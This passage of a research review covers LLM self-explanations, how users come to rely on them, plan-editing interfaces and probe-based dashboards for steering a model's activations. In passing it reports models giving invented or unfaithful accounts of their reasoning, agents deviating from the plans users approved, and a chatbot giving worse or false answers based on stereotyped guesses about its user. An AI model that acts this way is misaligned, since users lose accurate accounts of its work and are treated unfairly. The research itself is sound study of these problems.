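Mayne and colleagues tested whether the models had special knowledge of themselves by replacing each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The original explanations were better, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. With GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the other model's. In every family, an outside model's explanation gave roughly nine tenths of the benefit. This partly supports Sarkar, since most of what makes these explanations informative doesn't depend on self-knowledge. It also supports Ehsan and Riedl's view that an explanation can be useful without access to the model's workings.

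People may benefit much less than the language models did. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, first without and then with its explanation of its answer to a related question. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. They did best when the explanation stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. In other cases, a plausible detail could lead them to abandon a correct prediction. GPT-4 is an old model and the study was small, but the result is a concern for anyone who hopes to give users control through explanations, because a user who revised a prompt based on an explanation would feel much surer of the change but be hardly more likely to get it right.

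### How much a model can know about itself

The small advantage of a model's own explanations suggests that the model has some privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer couldn't get from its behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. The model predicted its behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour.

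Other apparent cases have not held up. Comsa and Shanahan reported that a model could identify its own sampling temperature, the setting that determines how random its choice of words is. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tested this by having models judge their own temperature and that of other models from the prompt and the generated sentence, and found that they were no better at judging their own. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) attributes the reports to surface cues that anyone can use.

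*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses a case that is harder to dismiss, in which researchers trained two models to make choices using randomly assigned weights. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't use common sense to infer how much each attribute counted. The models then reported the weights in a separate session, where they couldn't see their earlier choices. The reported weights correlated with those behind their choices at 0.54 for one model and 0.50 for the other. Training on accurate self-reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75. Even so, the models may have been recalling facts about themselves learned in training rather than observing their own decisions.

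The most direct experiments change a model's internal states but not its input text. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) did this and found that the model's reports changed accordingly. The researchers examined only the first token of each report, so the model could not infer the change from anything odd in its earlier words. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes that models can report accurately on their internal states, but do so inconsistently and sometimes make things up. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November survey, describes privileged access as possible for certain tasks but neither "universal" nor "reliable".

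Sarkar's "cannot" is therefore too strong as a claim about all models and tasks. His advice to designers still holds, though, because a user who reads a model's stated reason cannot tell whether it is accurate or invented. Also, none of these experiments examined anything like a model's reasons for the tone of an e-mail.

### What explanations do to reliance

Often, a user's more urgent question is whether the answer is right. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions with two possible answers. Each question came with an answer from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time. Theta's answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. The table shows how often people agreed with Theta.

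| | Neither | Explanation only | Sources only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Theta was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Appropriate reliance would mean high numbers in the first row and low ones in the second. Explanations raised agreement in both. Sources without an explanation raised it when Theta was right and lowered it when Theta was wrong. (People agreed so often with wrong answers because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

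Kim and colleagues told ChatGPT which answer to defend, right or wrong, and took the links from a different product, Perplexity, so neither the explanations nor the links could have been faithful accounts of how the model arrived at an answer. The links still helped, because people could compare them with the answer to find out whether it was true.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened one answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open any. The people who opened links may already have been more careful, so the links probably don't explain the whole difference.

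People agreed with Theta's wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7% of the time) than when it was consistent (83.3%). For example, one answer claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share about half. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves, so part of the difference may come from the questions. Kim and colleagues suggest that interfaces should automatically highlight contradictions.

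In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared explanations with confidence figures. They gave 100 students puzzles in which one panel of a picture grid was missing. Most of the students saw an AI's suggested answer, which was wrong for four of the ten puzzles. When the suggestion was wrong, students found the correct answer 16.2% of the time if they saw a language model's fluent explanation, and 37.5% of the time if they instead saw the model's probability for each option. In the first version of the paper, the researchers concluded that explanations substantially reduce people's ability to recover from the model's errors.

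The revised version, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gives a p-value of .055, treats the difference as not statistically significant, and concludes that the best form of support depends on the task. This more cautious reading is better because each group had only 20 students, so the percentages amount to about 13 and 30 correct answers out of 80. The first version also printed the same test statistic for recovery from errors as for overall accuracy, which looks like a mistake.

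A second experiment, with 80 students and logic questions from the American law school admission test, had the opposite result. Students who read the model's explanation got 72.5% of the questions right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the suggested answer and 47.0% for those who saw probabilities. They also recovered from 47.5% of the model's errors, compared with 27.5% and 35.0% for the other two groups, respectively. One possible reason is that a reader can check a verbal argument step by step against a verbal question, but has to translate a verbal account of a picture puzzle back into shapes. Another is that the probabilities were worse, because the model was often very confident in wrong answers to the logic questions. Cohen and colleagues changed the task, the model and the explanations together, so they can't separate these causes.

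Other studies mostly agree with the less favourable results. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased people's reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, and did not make their decisions more accurate on average. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

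Confidence figures and sources also have weaknesses. According to *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model's confidence estimate changes when researchers suppress certain phrases in its reasoning, so the figure depends partly on wording. Explaining the figure may add little. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high, but explaining its uncertainty changed neither their confidence nor how much they thought they relied on the AI.

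A model may choose poor sources to support its answer. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that models gave more weight to sources that looked methodical, but gave hardly less weight to sources with statistically impossible numbers. Letting the models reason first did not help. Users may catch what the model missed if they open the link to a source, but if nobody opens it, the link only makes the answer look better supported.

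### Contrasts

A contrast shows users what they could change, so it is the explanation most directly tied to control. A contrast the model writes itself is another self-explanation and can be just as wrong. The system can instead test the contrast with the same kind of comparison used for the enthusiasm slider, generating several drafts with the word "excited" and several without. The comparison takes time and computing power, but its result doesn't depend on the model's knowledge of itself.

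Most of the evidence on how people use contrasts comes from classifiers, where a contrast is the smallest change to a case that would flip the decision. *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, 2026) had 64 non-experts study a classifier through such examples. Everyone could generate as many new examples as they liked. One group could also choose which features the examples might change and how much each mattered. For the others, the system kept these settings fixed or varied them at random. The group with control understood the classifier no better and reported the most mental effort and frustration. People with fixed settings were the most likely to feel they understood it.

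Kölmel and colleagues also cite a study of loan decisions by Bove and colleagues, in which people understood more when they saw several contrasts than when they saw one. A designer might therefore do better to offer a few ready-made contrasts than settings for producing them. This may not carry over to generated text, because a draft can change in many ways at once and has no single decision to reverse.

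### Choosing an explanation for the task

The evidence favours explanations that users can check with the knowledge and time they have. If users can judge the output by reading it, as with a logical argument or a simple formula, the interface should explain the output rather than how the model produced it. The explanations of the law school questions were of this kind, and they helped even when the model was wrong.

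For factual questions, users need sources, and the interface has to make them want to open the links. Kim and colleagues suggest highlighting the sources or placing them above the explanation. Whether to add an explanation depends on how often the model is right. If people agreed with the model at the same rates as in Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding an explanation to the sources would lower their accuracy when the model was right less than about 57% of the time and raise it when the model was right more often. With a model that is right 90% of the time, their accuracy would rise from about 69% to 74%. But they would gain this accuracy by agreeing more often with a good model, not by getting better at spotting its mistakes, so adding an explanation is a poor choice where a single mistake could do serious harm.

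Ehsan and Riedl propose another approach for questions whose answers the user can't judge directly. The system breaks the question into smaller ones that are easier to check and also asks the model those. If the model gets an easy one wrong, the user has a reason to distrust the main answer.

The hardest cases are those where users can check neither the answer nor its parts. Zhang and Reicherts (2025) report in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* that, in two of their earlier studies, people often relied on AI recommendations appropriately for easy decisions but relied on them far too much for difficult ones. A persuasive explanation is most dangerous in these cases. A confidence figure can help if the designer has tested it on the same kind of task and found that the AI makes more errors when the figure is low. Cohen and colleagues estimated that accuracy on picture puzzles would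 have been 69.5% if a system had used the AI's answer only when the AI gave its top choice a much higher probability than its second, and otherwise kept the student's answer, compared with 60.5% for students who saw the probabilities and decided for themselves. They calculated this estimate afterwards from the same students' answers, so the rule still needs to be tested with new people.

Zhang and Reicherts prefer to support people's own reasoning before showing them a finished answer. In an investment study, one tool recommended funds and briefly explained each choice. The other asked people to write down their own plan first, then commented on what they had overlooked. With the second tool, people built slightly better diversified portfolios with fewer trades and worried less about whether to trust the AI, because they could relate its comments to their own thinking. But the second tool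 took more effort, and the first gave people more new ideas. Participants were evenly split on which they preferred.

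## Letting users edit plans and reasoning before the output

In Zhang and Reicherts' investment study, one tool had people write a plan and then commented on it. In many newer interfaces, the model writes the plan instead, and the user corrects it before the work begins. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor have this as a standard feature called plan mode. Other systems let users edit the model's assumptions about a picture, or the reasoning it writes before answering.

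### How the design works

These systems share a sequence of steps:

1. The user makes a request.
2. The system displays something between the request and the output, such as a list of steps, its assumptions or its written reasoning. It may also ask questions.
3. The user changes what is on display or answers the questions. The planning prototype in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) also lets users comment on one part of a plan or change its overall structure.
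4. The system produces the output from the edited version.

For the e-mail to a senior colleague, the plan might be to thank them, accept the offer to join the project and suggest a start date. A user who hasn't decided whether to join can delete the acceptance before the model writes a draft. But the edit only matters if the output follows the edited plan, and systems differ in how closely their outputs do.

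The link between plan and output is tightest in the slide editor that *ECHO* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes. The user clicks on a slide title and types an instruction, and the model translates it into operations from a fixed list, such as moving an element or changing its colour. Once the user confirms, ordinary software saves a snapshot and then carries out the operations. In a test on 11 real presentations, undoing the edits restored every file exactly. The model can still mistranslate the instruction. On a small set of test instructions, GPT-5 chose the right kind of operation about 79% of the time.

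In most agents, a model has to interpret the plan again as it works. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) cites a study of 16,991 runs of programming agents, in which the agents often deviated from the plans in their instructions. Good plans helped the agents solve problems, but poor plans led to worse results than no plan. So a user's edit to the plan may have no effect or make the result worse.

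### Microsoft's Plan Mode for spreadsheets

In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) tested whether a plan mode also suits spreadsheet users. These users often discover what they need while they build, so planning first may not suit them.

In their prototype for Excel, a user might ask for a household budget. A planning agent reads the workbook and asks about details such as the period and the sources of income. If the user skips a question, the agent makes an assumption and includes it in the plan instead of asking again. The plan has at most seven one-sentence steps and stays visible in a pane above the chat. Users can add, delete, reorder or rewrite steps there, or ask for changes in the chat. They can then run the whole plan, or run it up to a chosen step and look at the result before continuing.

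A separate agent edits the spreadsheet. The researchers first used a single agent for both planning and editing, but it sometimes tried to edit the spreadsheet while planning, or the plan while carrying it out.

The 24 participants used spreadsheets regularly, but almost none had used a spreadsheet agent. Each did one task in Plan Mode and a similar one in Act Mode, where the agent started work immediately. Some built a budget and a schedule from scratch, while others picked a holiday and a film from large datasets. The researchers balanced the order of the tasks and modes. Both modes ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since surpassed.

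| Average per task | Plan Mode | Act Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation turns | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Turns spent refining the spreadsheet | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Time in minutes | 10.4 | 8.8 |
| Text the model generated, in tokens (word fragments) | 11,000 | 17,000 |
| New requirements from the user | 6.5 | 6.4 |

The planning agent asked 99 questions, and participants answered 88 of them. In Plan Mode, people expressed 44% of their requirements in these answers and only 14% after the agent had edited the spreadsheet, compared with 41% after editing in Act Mode. Planning led people to state their requirements earlier, but it didn't shorten the conversation. By subtraction, people took 0.8 fewer turns for refinement but about 2.5 more for everything else. Planning did reduce computing, since the model wrote about a third less text.

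People used the plan itself much less. Only ten of the 24 changed the first plan, whether in the chat or in the pane. Two edited it in the pane, and six ran part of it. Yet 14 praised being able to edit and rearrange the steps as a way to control or steer the agent.

The finished spreadsheets differed little. The median budget had 9 kinds of content in Plan Mode and 10.5 in Act Mode, and people choosing a holiday or a film used a median of 4.5 columns of data in Plan Mode and 5 in Act Mode. Act Mode budgets had more than twice as many tables but not much more information. Satisfaction was almost identical, with 22 people very satisfied with their Plan Mode spreadsheet and 23 with their Act Mode one. Even so, participants preferred Plan Mode on nearly every question that compared the two tools, including which was easier to steer towards their goals.

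The preference was stronger for building a spreadsheet than for analysing data, and stronger for longer tasks. But the nine people who stated many requirements at the outset enjoyed Act Mode more, perhaps because they had already given much of the information the questions were meant to elicit.

Kumar and colleagues warn that their tasks, designed to take about 15 minutes, may have been too short to reveal differences. Their tutorial demonstrated Plan Mode's interface features but had no equivalent for Act Mode, which could have affected people's opinions. They also disclose that they work for Microsoft, which has since released Plan Mode in Excel.

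The study found no sign of more effective control, but it did not measure control directly. Nobody scored the spreadsheets against what each user had wanted, and a count of tables can't show whether a budget has the right ones. Because Plan Mode combined questions, an editable plan and partial runs, people may have liked it mainly for the questions, which were the part they used.

### Editing the model's reasoning

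*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to the text that a reasoning model writes before its answer. In the prototype, Hippo, DeepSeek-R1 writes the reasoning and GPT-4o divides it into topics, which appear one by one as a branching tree. GPT-4o also flags points that depend on the user's circumstances, such as the budget for a holiday, and Hippo pauses there for the user's input. Users can rewrite, delete, add or regenerate any part of the tree. Hippo then inserts the edited text where DeepSeek-R1's reasoning would normally go, and DeepSeek-R1 writes an answer that continues from it.

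Sixteen people tried Hippo and a baseline that showed the reasoning as plain text. They could edit the reasoning in both, which makes this a stricter comparison than one with an ordinary chatbot. Participants considered dilemmas such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating their food. On a seven-point scale, they rated their control at 5.75 with Hippo and 4.19 with the baseline, and their awareness of the model's assumptions at 6.25 with Hippo and 4.69 with the baseline. They also felt more confident about their decision with Hippo. The two systems did not differ statistically significantly in satisfaction with the answer, useful insights, caution when reading the answer or willingness to use the system in future.

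The control question was whether people "could easily control the intermediate reasoning steps", so a high rating shows that they found the tree easy to edit, but not that they influenced the answer. Pang and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not systematically check whether edits changed the output.

Some anecdotal evidence suggests that edits influence the answer. One participant added that the friend tended to "gaslight", and the answer then included advice on what to say if that happened, but adding the same fact to the original question might have worked as well. Deleting a passage is less certain to change the answer. Written reasoning can leave out what drives an answer, so the passage may never have mattered. The model may also return to a deleted idea because the question still suggests it. Hippo highlights links between sentences in the answer and parts of the tree,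 but GPT-4o finds these links by comparing meanings, so they don't show which parts of the tree influenced the answer.

Participants rarely edited the reasoning unless Hippo asked them something. With the plain text, only four typed in their own experiences or opinions. One of the others knew they could edit it but said, "I don't know where to start." With Hippo, everybody responded to the questions. As in Plan Mode, people gave the system new information mostly when it asked. But too many questions can make people doubt the model. One participant took the repeated requests for confirmation as a sign that it was not very good.

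### Editing what the model assumes about a picture

Wang and Pushkarna want users to intervene before they see a polished first version and fixate on it. Their system, the Proactive Co-Creator, therefore shows users how the model interprets a request before it generates a picture, story or video.

If a user asks for a cat hosting a party for its bunny friends, the system draws a diagram called a belief graph. The cat and bunnies have solid borders because the user mentioned them, while a patio has a dashed border because the model inferred it. Lines between the items show relationships such as "hosting". The user can delete the patio, change a relationship or choose a different breed of cat. They can also set how freely the model may invent things. At a medium setting it might add a party table, and at a high setting it might add a disco ball. The system also asks questions with three to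 five suggested answers, plus the option "You Decide".

Despite its name, the graph is not a direct view of the model's internal state. A language model combines the user's edits to the graph with their answers in a new text prompt, which the user can check, and another model makes the picture from that prompt. A detail can get lost in either step. One participant wanted the graph itself to go into the generator, to be more confident that complicated relationships would be preserved.

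The user study had only eight participants, all from the researchers' own institution, and five of them worked in AI research or engineering. They rated the system's effects on a five-point scale, where 3 meant no change. Agency averaged 4.09, control 3.89, ownership 3.22 and authorship 2.75. Colleagues may rate generously, and nobody tried a version without the editing features, so we can't tell from the ratings what those features contributed. Wang and Pushkarna call the findings exploratory for similar reasons.

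All eight said the questions gave them more agency than their usual tools did. Of the six who made the same comparison for the belief graph, four said it gave them more agency and two said it gave them less. One designer found the graph hard to use because its structure didn't match their thinking.

Suggested answers can also lead people away from their own ideas. One participant had picked from options at every step and, by the end, no longer knew whether the picture was what they had wanted. *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (2026) similarly reports that 11 of its 12 participants preferred to have the AI assemble a set of adjustable controls for them, yet they felt significantly less in control when it did. One explanation it offers is that people controlled execution, because they could adjust every setting, while the AI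 controlled framing, because it decided which settings there would be. By this distinction, a clarifying question gives users a say in execution but leaves much of the framing to the agent. In Plan Mode, 37% of new requirements came from answers to questions the agent had chosen to ask.

### What is an unused control worth?

Kumar and colleagues see value in controls that people don't use. They suggest that being able to follow the agent's work and intervene by hand may help users put their goals into practice, and that this improves the collaboration even if the output stays the same. There is a good case for this view, because a user who reads a seven-sentence plan, finds nothing wrong and runs it has made a real decision when they could have changed the plan.

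Kumar and colleagues also consider a less favourable reading, that the controls make people feel in control without giving them influence. People answered the agent's questions but mostly left its plan unedited, so the spreadsheets may largely reflect what the agent treated as important. The researchers connect this with automation bias, the tendency to go along with what a machine proposes. An editable plan differs from a placebo control as long as the agent follows the edits, but the difference has no practical effect for someone who approves every plan without reading it.

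Both readings fit the Plan Mode results. Choosing between them requires knowing whether people intervene when a plan is wrong, but the study didn't plant any errors. The results of other studies that looked at flawed plans mostly favour the second reading.

### Plausible but wrong plans

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people six everyday tasks to do with an agent in a simulation. About half could edit the agent's plan. Separately, about half could correct each action as the agent carried it out. The plans were good for three of the tasks and flawed for the other three.

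The currency task shows the problem most clearly. The user needed two transactions, but the plan put both into one step, and the agent could perform only one action per step. In the two groups that could not edit the plan, the task failed every time, yet only 11% and 20% of people distrusted the plan. In the two groups that could edit it, only 10% and 13% of people got a correct result. The tutorial had covered the one-action rule, but a reader who compared the plan with the request would have found both transactions there and might well have been satisfied.

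Between 79% and 97% of people in the groups without editing also trusted the other two flawed plans. These figures overstate the problem, because He and colleagues counted trust in the plan for paying a credit card bill as a mistake even though the agent still got the right result in 78% of fully automatic runs.

Unlike the spreadsheet users, these participants edited a lot. Of the 121 who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and they often made good plans worse. Average plan quality fell from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7 on a five-point scale. In an alarm-setting task with a perfect plan, success rates were 89% and 95% in the groups that couldn't edit it, but 75% and 82% in those that could. Involving people in the planning also increased mental demand and frustration. The participants couldn't tell which plans needed a change, so a low rate of editing isn't a bad sign in itself.

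The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a very old model, so its errors are a poor guide to those of current agents. The findings about how people judged the plans may still apply. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners about current coding tools, and six described skimming plans, limiting their reading time or passing quickly through the review. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One said repeated requests for confirmation had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Another had skipped a section that would have saved them 30 minutes during deployment.

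Skimming a plan can be reasonable if there is a better check later. One developer spent less than five minutes on a plan and then read the resulting code line by line. Even careful reading would not reveal every flaw. In one case, an agent's plan relied on a connection that a network restriction blocked, and the only record of the restriction was deep in another team's wiki.

For these reasons, approval rates are weak evidence of how well users review plans. Engineers approved 82% of the plans from a coding tool that Felder and colleagues discuss, and Fu and colleagues' participants confirmed 81.3% of the plans for their slides. Rates this high could result from good plans or inattentive users.

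Felder and colleagues built Waypoint to direct developers' attention to what matters. It replaces the usual long text with a structured plan that includes the agent's assumptions, its decisions and the criteria that the finished software must meet. Developers comment on particular items, the agent revises the plan, and they inspect the new version before authorising it. Sixteen developers compared Waypoint with the plan modes of Claude Code and Codex. With Waypoint, they directed more of their changes at what the software should do and how to verify it, and they reported more control, but they took longer. Giving this feedback is better than simply approving the plan, though it doesn't guarantee that developers catch more mistakes.

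People also can't catch errors that arise after the plan by previewing it. In He and colleagues' travel task, the plan was good, but the agent tended to select an itinerary that didn't match the request. It succeeded in 3% to 6% of cases when it ran alone and in 22% to 23% when people could correct its actions along the way.

### Goals that form only when a result is visible

Some people can't review a plan properly because they don't yet know what they want. Seven participants in the Plan Mode study said Act Mode made it easier or quicker to refine their work step by step. One participant liked it because "You can just change your mind on the fly." Asking more questions at the start wouldn't have helped much, since people can't report a preference they haven't formed. A designer in Wang and Pushkarna's study had the related difficulty of having to imagine what a prompt would look like as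 a picture. Some of Hippo's users wanted to edit the reasoning after seeing the answer.

This conflicts with the advice to intervene before generation. Users may fixate on a finished result if they see it early, but with only a plan they may have to guess what it will produce. A system can reduce both problems by showing part of the result or an approximation that takes little compute. Plan Mode's partial runs work this way.

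*SHRIMP* (Schroder, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for robots. A user types a task such as clearing a table, and a language model turns it into a sequence of movements. A simulated robot performs the movements before the real one does. Because the simulation includes physics, the user can see whether a bowl dropped at the edge of a bin lands inside or falls off, which would be hard to judge from a written plan.

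Thirty-five people used three versions of the system: one with an editable plan, one with a read-only plan, and one with no visible plan. They felt more in control and found the system more transparent with the editable plan than with no visible plan.

### When a preview is worth its cost

In a rough calculation, the decision depends on four quantities: the chance *p* that the system would misunderstand the request, the chance *d* that the user notices the mistake in the preview and corrects it, the time *s* saved by correcting it there instead of in the finished work, and the time *r* spent on the review.

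Expected saving = *p* × *d* × *s* − *r*

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the system misunderstands 30% of requests, the user catches half of these mistakes, and a review takes two minutes. The preview then saves time only if an early correction saves more than about 13 minutes (2 ÷ 0.15). Few mistakes in a simple household budget would take that long to fix, but mistakes in software can easily take longer. One developer whom Felder and colleagues interviewed had worked without a plan and ended up with more changes than they could review. The formula leaves out the risk that users spoil a good plan, and harm that can't be measured in minutes, such as a payment to the wrong account.

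The developers' habits roughly fit this logic, since they often gave small changes directly to the agent and planned more carefully for large features, unfamiliar systems and sensitive components. A reliable undo function makes a preview less necessary because mistakes do less harm. In the slide editor, for example, a user can look at the changed slide and undo the change if it is wrong.

Fu and colleagues' 14 participants finished faster with the slide editor, in 13.2 minutes compared with 17.8, and reported a lower workload. But the alternative was PowerPoint with ChatGPT in a separate window, so they may have saved time only because they didn't have to copy text back and forth. This makes the study weak evidence that the preview itself saves time. The reported workload totals also don't match the averages of the six ratings that should make them up.

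Delays before the output can be useful. In *CoQuest*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) had 20 researchers develop research questions with an AI system that took a while to respond. The delays gave participants a chance to think about several questions at once, and were associated with a larger number of questions and a stronger sense of control. Liu, Yu and colleagues suggest slowing such systems down on purpose, though people waiting for a routine e-mail probably wouldn't want this.

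Designers have the most influence over *d*, the chance that users catch a mistake. The studies suggest asking a few questions about things that only the user can know, since people answer questions far more readily than they edit plans. The plan should be short and mark the assumptions that would change the result most. It is best to ask for confirmation only before steps that are hard or impossible to undo, so that users don't get used to approving steps without checking them. For a two-paragraph e-mail, a draft is usually a better preview than a plan, because it takes hardly any longer to read.

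## Showing users the model's internal state and letting them adjust it

An edited plan reaches the model as text, and the model may not follow it. Some research interfaces give users more direct control by measuring values inside the model as it runs, showing them under labels such as "age" or "formality", and letting users change them. Because these readings come from the model's computation, they don't depend on the model describing itself accurately, as a self-explanation does. But the readings can still be wrong, the labels can mislead, and most of the evidence comes from small studies of small models.

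### How to read and change activations

A language model splits text into tokens and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for the token, called activations. This list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Many properties of a text correspond roughly to directions in this space. For example, the activations for a more formal text tend to lie further along a "formal" direction.

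A linear probe measures how far the activations lie along one such direction. To train a probe for formality, researchers collect activations from texts that they know to be formal or informal, and fit a list of weights θ, one per activation, that best separates the two groups. For new activations x, the probe's estimate is:

p = sigmoid(x·θ), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

The dot product x·θ multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results. The sigmoid function turns the total into a number between 0 and 1, which an interface can show as a percentage.

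Activation steering adds a direction to the activations while the model generates. The writing tool DimSteer uses this formula:

h' = h + ‖h‖ Σ α_k v_k

Here h is the original activations and h' is the changed ones. Each slider k has a direction v_k of length 1 and a position α_k. Σ adds up the contributions of all the sliders. Multiplying by ‖h‖, the length of h, keeps the change proportional to the size of the activations.

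As an invented example, take a model with only two activations per token. While it drafts the e-mail to the senior colleague, they are h = (3, 4). A probe for a calm tone has the weights (0.6, −0.8), so:

x·θ = 3 × 0.6 + 4 × (−0.8) = −1.4, and p = sigmoid(−1.4) ≈ 0.20

The probe gives a 20% chance that the tone is calm. The user moves a "calm" slider to 0.5. The probe's weights have length 1, so the system can use them as the steering direction, and the length of h is √(3² + 4²) = 5:

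h' = (3, 4) + 5 × 0.5 × (0.6, −0.8) = (4.5, 2)

The probe's total is now 4.5 × 0.6 + 2 × (−0.8) = 1.1, and its estimate rises to about 75%. It had to rise, because the system pushed the activations in exactly the direction that the probe measures. Checking whether the e-mail became calmer requires reading the new draft.

The push also affects anything else that depends on the same numbers. If the first activation tracked curtness, its rise from 3 to 4.5 would make the e-mail calm but curt. Researchers call directions with such side effects entangled.

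### TalkTuner: a chatbot's picture of its user

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) started this line of work with a system named TalkTuner. A panel beside the chat shows the model's current estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a percentage. Users can pin an estimate at 100% or 0%, and the chatbot then answers again.

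The researchers used LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model with 5,120 activations per token in each layer. They had no real chats labelled with users' characteristics, so they generated 13,900 conversations by having language models play different kinds of users. They then added the start of a chatbot reply to each conversation, "I think the gender of this user is" (or age, and so on), and trained a probe on the activations at the last word.

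Asking the model directly worked less well. When Chen and colleagues asked it for the user's gender, it declined to guess in 88% of conversations. In one example, the middle layers pointed to the right answer, but the last two layers overrode it.

For steering, the researchers trained separate "control" probes on the activations at the end of the user's own message. They tested these with 30 questions per attribute, such as how to style hair for a formal event. For each question, they generated two answers with opposite settings, and GPT-4 judged which answer was better suited to, for example, a woman than a man.

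| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the reading probes | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Steering success with control probes | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Steering success with reading probes | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

GPT-4 would have been right about half the time by guessing, so the control probes clearly changed the answers in the intended direction. Chance variation between runs can't explain this, because the model always chose the most likely next token. But the researchers picked questions whose answers should depend on the attribute, and they compared opposite extremes. They also didn't test for unwanted changes, some of which were serious. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. With the user's status set to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

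The best direction for reading an attribute was not the best for changing it. Chen and colleagues suspect that pushing along the reading direction moves the activations outside the range the model normally produces. TalkTuner therefore uses one set of probes for the percentages and another for the pins, so users who pin a guess adjust a slightly different quantity from the one they see.

### What TalkTuner's users found

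Nineteen people, mostly with scientific or technical backgrounds, asked the chatbot for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. They used a plain chat window, one with the dashboard, and one with the dashboard and its controls. After six turns of conversation, the probes' guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. The probes were much more accurate on the artificial conversations, where the language models had been told to make the user's characteristics show.

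Averaged over all turns, the dashboard's accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women. After one woman told the chatbot, "I don't own any dresses," the dashboard showed her as a man with little schooling. It showed another woman the same way after she asked for camping ideas. The study had too few participants to establish a gender gap, but the mistakes follow familiar stereotypes. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) found that other language models also infer gender and race from stereotyped cues. For some groups, they did so even after users had stated their identity at the start. Steering the models with a probe's weights countered the effect.

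Nearly half of TalkTuner's participants found biased answers by changing the settings. One had asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary and got an eight-day one after setting the socioeconomic status to low. Three noticed more detailed answers when they set the gender to male. A fourth participant, a woman, also got better answers that way, and said it made her sad that the settings that produced them didn't match her own profile. Such one-off comparisons can mislead, but they let people investigate the chatbot in a way that a plain chat window doesn't.

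Five participants said it was uncomfortable to see the guesses about them, and one woman felt a little offended when the chatbot guessed wrong about her. Another participant pointed out that a poor user might have to set their own status to "low" to correct a mistake. Even so, on a seven-point scale, participants on average rated their wish to see the guesses in future at 6.11 and their wish to use the controls at 6.00.

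Chen and colleagues report that the dashboard increased users' sense of control, but their questionnaire didn't measure this directly. The closest items were about whether the suggestions improved after people used the controls and whether the answers changed as expected. The evidence comes mainly from interviews, in which participants said they valued being able to correct the chatbot's model of them.

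### Wrong about the user, right about the model

One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, although he had never mentioned his gender. The dashboard showed that the model was wrongly treating him as a woman, which explained the suggestions. Chen and colleagues saw several such cases.

A dashboard's accuracy about its users is therefore a poor measure of its faithfulness. A label such as "answering as if you were a woman" would be clearer than "gender: female", and might be less hurtful. If a user pins the opposite value and the answer hardly changes, the model's guess probably didn't matter much for that question.

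The opposite problem can arise when a dashboard displays the chatbot's own character. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026), 246 participants chatted with a small Llama model for ten minutes and then rated its traits. Some saw a chart of six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (a tendency to flatter or agree with the user), that changed after every message. Others saw a fixed chart or no chart.

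People with either chart gave ratings closer to the model's scores than people without one, and the changing chart helped more than the fixed one. Both effects were fairly small. Those without a chart grew more confident that they could predict the model's behaviour, although they were no more accurate.

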